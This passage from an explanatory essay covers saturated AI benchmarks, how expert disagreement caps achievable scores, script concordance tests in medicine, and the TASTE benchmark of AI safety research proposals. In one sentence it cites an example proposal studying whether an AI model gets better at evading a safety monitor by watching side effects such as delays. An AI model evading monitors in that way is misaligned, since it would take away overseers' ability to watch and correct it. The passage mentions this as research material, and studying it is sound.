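Four tasks are a small sample of accounting, however many times a model repeats them. Twenty perfect attempts also don't rule out occasional failures, since a model that failed one attempt in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. The tasks were simplified versions of those in a larger benchmark, APEX-Accounting, which Mercor built with the company Ramp, according to Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The full benchmark has 100 tasks, and the highest score listed in Mercor's *The AI Productivity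 Index for Accounting* is 71.5%. Nobody has published a score for accountants on it.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this subject. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and sells their expertise to AI developers. Barton argues that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and Mercor would be paid for that work. This interest is a reason to repeat the study independently. Still, the gap between 37% and 100% is large, and even the best accountant in the study did worse than the model.

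### Why a saturated test stops ranking

GPQA Diamond is now saturated. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third models were 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half of the 198 questions, while the 95% margin of error for a score of 95% is 3 points either way. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Anthropic also considers it saturated and plans to stop reporting it, according to R&D World.

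OpenAI's results for five models show how much a saturated test can obscure differences between models. In Terminal-Bench Science (last column), models carry out scientific research workflows on a computer.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | not given | 22.4% |
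| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond but 42 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science. Judged by GPQA Diamond alone, the two models would seem about equally good at science.

As on MMLU, the last few points may depend on faulty questions. GPT-6 Astra missed about 8 of the 198 questions. labindex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If so, the model matched the key on at least half of the invalid questions. The NYU post had suggested that once models score above the share of sound questions, further gains will come largely from predicting the question writers' mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 165 of the questions and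 found 6 on which stronger models tended to agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong on those six, or the models may have fallen for the same plausible wrong answer.

Saturation also makes it harder to compare people. Mercor had planned to measure how much accountants improve with help from AI, but a model working alone already scored 100%, so good and mediocre accountants could both have got full marks with AI. A perfect score also can't show how much better the model is than the accountants, because the model might have done just as well on tasks twice as hard.

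### The hardest tests

FrontierMath lasted only slightly longer than most benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of its problems. In spring 2026 the best score was 50%, and the benchmark's developers expected it to saturate in the next year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

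Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the first version of Tier 4 in autumn 2025. Epoch AI corrected or removed many faulty problems in June 2026, leaving 43, two of which are public. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (OpenAI rounds this to 98%), which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

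OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. That access can't explain most of the result. Epoch AI held back the other 20 problems, and the June update removed only seven from the whole tier. If the held-back problems stayed private, at least 13 of them remained in the test, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one. Claude Fable 5.1, whose developer doesn't have that access, solved 87.8%.

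Nobody has measured how mathematicians do on Tier 4. The pooled score of all experts should be close to 100%, because a mathematician supplied a solution to each problem. One mathematician alone would probably solve very few, since the problems come from many branches of mathematics and each can take days. GPT-6 Astra's 98% is far above what any individual could be expected to score, but a model can at best equal what mathematicians have collectively worked out on this test.

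Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it is obsolete to test models' reasoning with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish within hours. Adding pictures can still make a settled question hard for models. Epoch AI's researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. Top models scored around 40% in May 2026. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

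Other evaluators keep the format and choose harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) used HLE-Diamond, a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, and the hard part of CritPt, a physics benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on both, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators need experts who can still write such questions. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo interviewed a linguistics expert who used to find three or four tasks a week that o3 could not do, but found this harder after GPT-5 arrived.

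Another option is to ask questions that no person has answered, such as the 68 open problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of these solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions were not bound by the benchmark's budget, so they don't count towards any model's score.

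## Why do experts disagree, and how does that limit a score?

Once a proof checker accepts a solution to an Erdős problem, mathematicians have little left to argue about. Business plans and treatment decisions have no such check, so benchmark developers ask experts to judge the answers, and the experts often disagree. If a model earns points by matching one expert's verdicts, and other experts would have given different ones, even a perfect model will lose points, and how many it loses depends on why the experts disagree.

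### Six causes of disagreement

Suppose a bakery applies for a $50,000 loan. Two experienced lenders at the same bank assess the application. Anna would approve it and Ben would refuse it.

| Cause | Why Ben refuses | What would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | He read a profit of $80,000 as $8,000 | Asking him to check the figure |
| Missing information | He knows that roadworks will close the street, and Anna doesn't | Letting them share what they know |
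| Different values | Both expect a 5% risk of default, but he cares more about avoiding losses and less about helping local businesses | Seeing whether they still disagree once they have the same facts |
| Tacit criteria | The plan reminds him of others that failed, though he can't say how | Comparing his stated rules with his decisions |
| Severity | He refuses more applications of every kind | Comparing their approval rates on the same applications |
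| Inconsistency | He would have approved it on another day | Giving him the same application again months later |

A misreading is an error by any standard, and Ben would presumably withdraw his refusal once someone pointed it out. If he knows about the roadworks, Anna should reconsider. Discussion can settle both cases, and the raters for TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, used it. Discussion may not settle a difference in values, because Ben can understand Anna's reasons and still weigh them differently.

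### Level, occasion and pattern noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, study variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Two doctors may give identical patients different diagnoses, for example, or a judge may decide differently in the morning and the afternoon. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein divide this variation into three parts:

- Level noise is a difference in average severity. One judge gives longer sentences than another across the board.
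- Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency. The same judge gives a different sentence when tired or in a hurry.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. A judge who is lenient overall may be harsh when the victim was vulnerable, so two judges would rank the same ten cases differently.

Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of these and that it reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. In one study they describe, the average prison sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

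Level noise is fairly easy to correct. If one judge's sentences average nine years and another's average five on the same cases, a researcher can compare each sentence with the average of the judge who gave it. This correction does not remove pattern noise, where Ben's values and tacit criteria would show up.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing any correct answers, by giving several employees the same realistic case and comparing their verdicts. In an example Nesterak cites from the book, insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the underwriters differed by about 55%.

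### Two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has twice run a large test of this kind on its own reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014, when they chaired the conference, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two committees, which separately judged the same 166 papers.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
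|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9% of those they both reviewed. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 accepted only 22 of those. A different set of reviewers would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, although the sample is small and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that 38% to 64% would be accepted again.

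The 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected by chance. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Some of the disputed papers were borderline. On others, the reviewers valued different things, or only one committee spotted a flaw.

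Cortes and Lawrence also split about 6,000 review scores from 2014 into three parts. They treated each score, on a scale of 1 to 10, as the sum of the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general severity and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Severity accounted for only 9% of the variation, and shared and personal opinion accounted for almost equal shares of the rest. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the personal part mixes lasting differences in taste with misreadings and bad moods.

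Experts can also agree and be wrong, so more agreement between reviewers would not necessarily have produced a better conference. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Seven years later, they found no significant correlation between accepted papers' review scores and how often those papers had been cited (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match), and only a weak one for rejected papers (0.22). However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

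### Can experts explain their own criteria?

If experts could write down exactly how they judge, a model could follow their rules. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts, who averaged 6.4 years' experience. The experts read business proposals generated from patents and scored each on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and scoring criteria, and explained their reasoning on some examples.

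The researchers used this information to adapt a language model to each expert. Their main technique, model editing, makes targeted changes inside a trained model. They tested the results on 438 proposals, counting a match only if the model gave exactly the expert's score.

| Information about the expert | Average match across the nine experts |
|---|---|
| Background only | 29.4% |
| Background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
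| Background, criteria and example reasoning | 24.3% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered the match for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The largest drop was from 31.7% to 18.3%. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising.

The drop could also be due to a weak model. LLaMA-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024 that is far behind today's best. Even after editing, it matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4.1% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. A model this poor at the task may have handled longer descriptions badly. Repeating the experiment with a leading model would be a much better test of whether the experts' criteria were incomplete.

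The experts were not very consistent with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 25% had fallen by one point and 37.5% had risen by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. But if experts match their own earlier scores only 37.5% of the time, a model that matches 29.4% of the experts' scores is closer to the practical limit than it seems.

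### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same verdict. It can look high even when their verdicts are only weakly related. Suppose two experts each approve 80 of 100 answers. They both approve 66 and both reject 6, so they agree on 72%.

If each expert had approved 80% of the answers at random, they would both have approved 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both rejected 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They would have agreed on 68% by chance. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the formula, in which *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

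kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125

These experts' agreement is only an eighth of the way from chance to perfect. If each had approved half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 72% agreement would give a kappa of 0.44.

Careful experts can still have a low kappa. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, if one verdict is much more common than the other. When nearly all the answers are good, experts have few clear failures to agree on. Kappa is therefore worth reporting alongside raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

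Kappa was 0.33 in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment and 0.34 in the 2021 one, so the reviewers were about as consistent the second time, even though the conference had grown.

Ratings on a scale have a similar problem. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers about managerial decisions from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But most ratings were near the top of the scale. If one expert rates two answers 5 and 4 and another rates them 4 and 5, both think the answers are good, but their rankings are opposite.

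### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest score that any answerer could expect when the labels come from experts who disagree. It is easiest to calculate when experts choose between two options, such as two draft contracts.

Suppose one draft is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Their agreement rate *A* is therefore:

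*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Multiplying this out gives 2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)². If experts do better than chance, taking the square root gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. With *A* = 0.71, 2*A* − 1 is 0.42 and its square root is about 0.648, so *p*, the chance that an expert picks the better draft, is about 0.82. A perfect model always picks the better draft, so it matches an expert only when that expert is right, and its expected score against one expert is about 82%.

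Adding experts raises the ceiling. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

With five experts, the ceiling is about 0.96. These ceilings are expected scores, so a model's actual score can fall above or below them by chance. On a test of 100 pairs marked by one expert, a perfect model would usually score between 75% and 90%.

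A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Their agreement rate, 71% here, is therefore not a ceiling on the model's score, although researchers often treat it as one. Two experts may disagree because either made a mistake, whereas a perfect model would disagree with an expert only when the expert made one. Richie and colleagues showed this effect in simulations where two annotators labelled items partly at random and a simple model learned from their labels. On average, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. A model that scores 75% against experts who agree 71% of the time may therefore still have room to improve.

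### Shared mistakes and equally good options

The formula assumes that one option really is better, that experts make mistakes independently and that every item is equally hard. If any of these assumptions fails, the same 71% agreement can produce a very different ceiling.

| What could produce 71% agreement | Perfect model's score against one expert | Against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes on equally hard items | 82% | 92% |
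| Every expert makes the same mistake on 20% of items, with independent mistakes on the rest | 61% | 69% |
| The better option is obvious on 42% of items, and neither is better on the other 58% | 71% | 71% |

For example, suppose every expert makes the same mistake on 20% of the pairs, choosing the worse draft because it is longer and more polished. On the remaining pairs, each expert is right 76% of the time. Two experts then agree on 71% of all pairs, but each is right on only 61%. A model that always chooses the better draft can't score above 80%, however many experts join the panel, because they are all wrong on the same 20%. A model that shares the experts' mistake on those pairs but is right on all the others would score 81% against one expert, 20 points more than the perfect model.

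Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove an upper limit on experts' average accuracy that allows for some shared mistakes. It assumes that each expert is at least as likely to be right when another expert is right as when the other is wrong. Average accuracy then can't exceed the square root of average agreement, counting each expert's perfect agreement with themselves. With a large panel this self-agreement hardly matters, so 71% agreement limits average accuracy to about 84%. The limit follows because experts agree whenever they are both right. Their actual accuracy may be lower, because they can also agree on wrong answers.

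When neither option is better, adding experts to the panel doesn't help. In every 100 pairs, 42 are obvious and everyone agrees on them. Two experts agree by chance on half of the other 58, so they agree on 71 pairs in total. The model also matches the majority on half of those 58, whether the panel has three experts or 99.

Real tests usually mix easy and hard items. If experts make independent mistakes and are right at least half the time on every item, 71% agreement puts the ceiling on a score against one expert's answers between 71% and 82%, and the formula gives the top of that range. We can't tell from the agreement rate which assumptions hold. Corrada-Emmanuel similarly argues that logical consistency alone can't establish whether a test has a correct answer key, and that people need knowledge of the subject to decide.

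Estimates from real data can vary even more. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how much of a language model's error was unavoidable because people disagree, using texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.41 people each. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 38% to 103%, although the true share cannot exceed 100%. The most cautious analysis supported only the claim that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

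Small panels can miss disagreement. If 70% of people would call a text angry and 30% would not, three people will all give the same answer 37% of the time, and the text will look undisputed. Inoshita also distinguishes three standards: one randomly chosen person, a majority vote and the full spread of answers. Each has its own ceiling, so anyone claiming that a model has "reached the human ceiling" needs to specify the standard and how many people provided the labels.

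### Contested items can hide a weak model

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how disagreement among experts affects comparisons between them and models. It used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for signs of disease and for medical devices such as tubes. The majority's label served as the answer key for scoring three other radiologists and several models.

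The other three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the panel of five was unanimous and 63% where it split three to two. The 63% is close to the 60% we would expect if a new radiologist sided with the majority as often as the original five did.

Contested X-rays also concealed large differences in skill. The gap was widest for medical devices:

| Panel's verdict on medical devices | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3.0 |
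|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The radiologists outscored the model by 26 points on X-rays where experts agreed unanimously, but by only 5 on the most contested ones. If a test contained mostly contested cases, the model would look almost as good as a radiologist. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when even experts get low scores.

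Sorting items this way can mislead if researchers use the same people to select the items and to set the human baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that choosing items on which raters disagree can make another human judge look better than the raters. Suppose three equally skilled graders mark essays as pass or fail, and a researcher keeps only the essays on which the first two disagree. The first two now agree with each other 0% of the time, but the third must agree with one of them on every essay, so the third's average agreement with them is 50%. A language model in the third position would have the same undeserved advantage. In the X-ray study, Elangovan and colleagues avoided this by using three radiologists who were not on the panel.

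### Should disagreement be averaged away or kept?

Kahneman and his co-authors treat unwanted disagreement as error. Kahneman gave Nesterak the equation behind this view:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose the right premium for a policy is $10,000, and underwriters' quotes average $11,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. The mean squared error is 1,000² + 3,000², or 10 million, so the typical error is about $3,200. If the company averages nine independent quotes, the noise falls to a third, or $1,000, but the bias stays the same, so the typical error drops to about $1,400. Sibony and Sunstein recommend combining several judgements for this reason, and note that hospitals sometimes ask five or six doctors and take the majority or the average.

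The calculation works because there is a correct premium. Lin and colleagues argue that experts who judge business proposals can apply different but reasonable standards, and that a model should represent this range of views instead of imitating one "correct" expert. They cite Davani and colleagues, who show that majority voting can erase important differences between the people who label data.

An answer key based on a majority vote can lose information about how much experts disagree. If 60 of 100 specialists would advise a thyroid patient to wait and 40 would operate, the key marks "operate" as wrong, just as it would if 99 advised waiting. A patient would want to know how divided the specialists were, and a benchmark that kept the full spread of answers could reward a model for telling them.

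Disagreement can be useful even when some of the verdicts are wrong. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that they don't always reject the same type of paper. They traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 later appeared elsewhere. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

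The two positions are close, since both accept some differences in judgement and they disagree about which to keep. Kahneman defined noise as unwanted variability, and told Nesterak that a team of people with different expertise should bring different views to a problem. On the other side, few people would count Ben's misreading of $80,000 as a valuable perspective.

Asking people the same question again can help show whether their disagreement is noise or a stable difference of opinion. Hashimoto and Bernstein, with colleagues at Stanford, developed a method called disagreement deconvolution, which separates the two by estimating how consistent each person is. The bank could apply the same idea to the bakery loan by correcting the profit figure, telling both lenders about the roadworks and asking them again in three months. If Ben changes his mind, his first refusal was probably noise, and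 averaging would have been reasonable. If he still refuses, averaging could hide a real difference in values. But a lender who always refuses applicants from one neighbourhood out of prejudice would also be consistent, so someone still has to examine the lender's reasons.

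## Can a panel of experts or a later outcome replace the answer key?

Researchers who test language models on judgement questions compare the models' answers with those of experts or with later outcomes. Both methods have problems, much like those a bank faces when it tests its new lenders. The bank can compare the new lenders' decisions with those of its most experienced staff, but the experienced staff may all miss the same thing. It can also wait five years and see which borrowers repaid, but it will never find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

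### Giving credit for more than one answer

The medical students in Lille took the script concordance test, which is used to assess how doctors in training reason when information is incomplete. Bernard Charlin and colleagues at the University of Montreal designed it. A "script" is a doctor's mental picture of how an illness usually presents.

For example, an item might describe a 30-year-old woman with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is that she took a 12-hour flight two days ago. The student rates how this fact changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

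Members of a reference panel rate the same item beforehand. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 6 of 10 panellists chose +1, 3 chose +2 and 1 chose 0, those answers earn credits of 1, 0.5 and about 0.17.

| Student's rating | Panellists who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
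| 0 | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote would have marked +2 as wrong. This method keeps some of the panel's disagreement, but it also means experts don't get full marks. If another doctor answered with the same probabilities as the panel (60% for +1, 30% for +2 and 10% for 0), their expected credit would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. On items as contested as this one, a score of 77% is as good as a typical panellist's.

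The credits also depend on who is on the panel. Gagnon, Charlin and colleagues (2005), in *Assessment in the context of uncertainty*, recommended at least ten panellists and found that going beyond 20 added little. A panel of ten can still misrepresent the profession on a single item. If specialists as a whole are evenly split between +1 and +2, a panel of ten will divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the less popular answer will then earn at most 0.43. These errors largely average out over a long test.

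### Experience raises scores, and so does caution

The main evidence for the test's validity is that scores tend to rise with experience. Specialists usually outscore residents (doctors in specialist training), who usually outscore students. We would expect this if the test measures clinical judgement, but the argument is partly circular. Experienced doctors wrote the standard, so other experienced doctors' answers will resemble it, even if the whole generation shares an outdated habit.

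Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) made a more practical objection in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They found that people could score higher by avoiding the ends of the scale. Suppose a test has the flight item and a second item on which 5 panellists chose +2, 4 chose +1 and 1 chose 0. A student who can tell that both facts support the hypothesis, but not how strongly, could answer +1 both times and earn 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 marks out of 2. Answering +2 both times would earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

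Test writers can reduce this advantage by including more items on which most of the panel chose −2 or +2. They can also merge the ratings into three: less likely, no change and more likely. Merging removes any reward for choosing the milder rating, but the test then no longer measures whether a student can tell a strong clue from a weak one.

The panel can also be wrong. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease and then gets a negative result from a test that is right 90% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. The chance of disease falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%. If most panellists answered "no change", they would be wrong, but a student who gave the same answer would get full marks.

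Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant for situations where research gives no clear answer, and that an item like this belongs in an ordinary exam. I think that reply works for the negative test result, where arithmetic settles the answer. It works less well when half the panel chooses −1 and half chooses +1, because both answers then earn full credit even though the two groups disagree about whether the fact counts for or against the diagnosis. Such an item may be badly written, and a test writer should at least ask the panellists for their reasons before using it.

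### Language models on 750 script concordance items

McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave ten language models 750 script concordance items from ten medical datasets. They compared the models with medical students, residents and attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 68%, followed by GPT-4o at about 64%. The models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

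The models chose −2 and +2 too often, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. This could matter in a clinic, because a doctor who treats a modest clue as decisive may stop looking for other explanations. But the scoring method makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from poor reasoning. On the flight item, a model that answers +2 loses half a mark, although nine of the ten panellists also say the flight makes a clot more likely. If the scale had only three ratings, the model would get full marks. Rescoring the answers on that scale would show how often the models got the direction wrong and how often they only overstated the size of the effect.

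These scores also come from older models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and models have since improved a lot on other medical and scientific tests. The result is therefore better evidence about how the test treats extreme answers than about what current models can do.

### Ten researchers judge 135 proposals

Research funders and managers face a similar problem to doctors, since they have to choose between projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from such choices in AI safety, the field that studies the risks of AI systems and how to reduce them. A model reads two research proposals and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

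Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research prompts. One prompt asked how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had not thought to test. One proposal was to measure whether an AI model gets better at evading the monitor when the model can observe side effects such as delays.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and assigned four of them to each prompt. The researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each prompt had two separate pairs, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's scores against those of researchers who had not heard its discussion.

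Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The discussions changed the rate of agreement only among confident researchers.

| Confidence of the researcher who gave the verdict | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
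| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% therefore came from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement was slightly lower after discussion. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points even if we treat them as independent, so the improvement over the 59% for confident researchers before discussion could be luck. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which is some evidence that discussion did more than pool two opinions.

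The recordings help explain why agreement was so low. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about earlier work, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can clear up most of these. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

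### Which pairs made the final benchmark

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different prompts because the researchers used the same scale for all of them.

This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so a model that misjudged it could have lost almost a quarter of the marks for a single mistake. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

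They estimate human agreement on the final set at 77%. In most pairs, the proposals came from different prompts, and often no other researcher had scored both, so they took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to enforce the limit of ten, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they chose those pairs at random.

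The 77% is the human baseline here. A judge who is always right could beat it, but would still match one researcher's labels only about 87% of the time, according to the formula for the agreement ceiling. The 87% is rough, because the formula assumes equally reliable raters and Baig and colleagues chose the labels for confidence.

### Nineteen models, mostly close to chance

Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, ahead of the much more capable Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%).

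The scores look a lot like guessing. If 19 models each chose at random from each of the 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score just under 60% and the worst just over 40%. Baig and colleagues found almost exactly that range, and the 19 scores average 52%. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 has better judgement than the other models.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not simply guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. With the prompts visible, it also did much better on pairs whose proposals came from different prompts (69% matched the label) than on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same prompt (31%).

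The models appear to have scored low on same-prompt pairs because they often favoured the proposal that fitted the prompt more closely. Their instructions, which the researchers also received, were to judge the quality of an idea and not how well it answered the prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the scores of five leading models on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points. This looks more like a failure to follow the marking instructions than an inability to judge research, though an assistant that makes this mistake would still give a funder bad advice.

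Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 54%, and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

### Did anyone have enough time?

The labels record quick impressions that a colleague had briefly challenged. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score the 15 proposals for five prompts, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them with a partner, or four minutes per proposal. A funding committee about to commit four months of two people's time would probably want longer, and might come to different conclusions.

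The models had no partner to point out their misreadings, and misreading was one of the main causes of disagreement between people. Before discussion, the researchers' own agreement was close to chance, so it would be more accurate to say that the models trailed researchers who had discussed the proposals than researchers in general.

We could test how much this matters by letting two models argue about each pair, or by giving a model a day to search the literature. More effort may not help, since Fable 5 was the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing proposals side by side and when scoring them one at a time.

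### Whose preferences are in the labels?

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels (41%). Other researchers broadly agreed with them, so the labels reflect more than one person's tastes. A model that shared this researcher's tastes would still have an advantage.

Four proposals, which appear ten times each, also have a large influence. If we drop every pair that contains one of them, 52 pairs remain. Human agreement on these is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. With so few pairs, an 8-point gap could easily be chance.

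Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair on importance, novelty and feasibility. They then calculated how closely these ratings tracked the models' choices and the researchers' labels, to see which qualities went with a preference.

| Quality, as each model rated it | Correlation with that model's own choice | Correlation with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
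| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models tended to choose the proposal they considered more important, while the researchers tended to prefer the one the models considered more novel. The models may be poor judges of importance, in which case their low scores are accurate. Or they may judge importance reasonably well but give it more weight than these ten researchers did, who were told to penalise ideas that repeated published work. In that case, the benchmark is counting a difference in values as an error. A panel's labels can't distinguish between these two explanations.

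### The cost of keeping only clear cases

After discussion, both sides had a preference in 8,511 comparisons of proposals across different prompts. Only 135 of these (1.6%) met the filters' requirements for strong confidence and a two-point gap.

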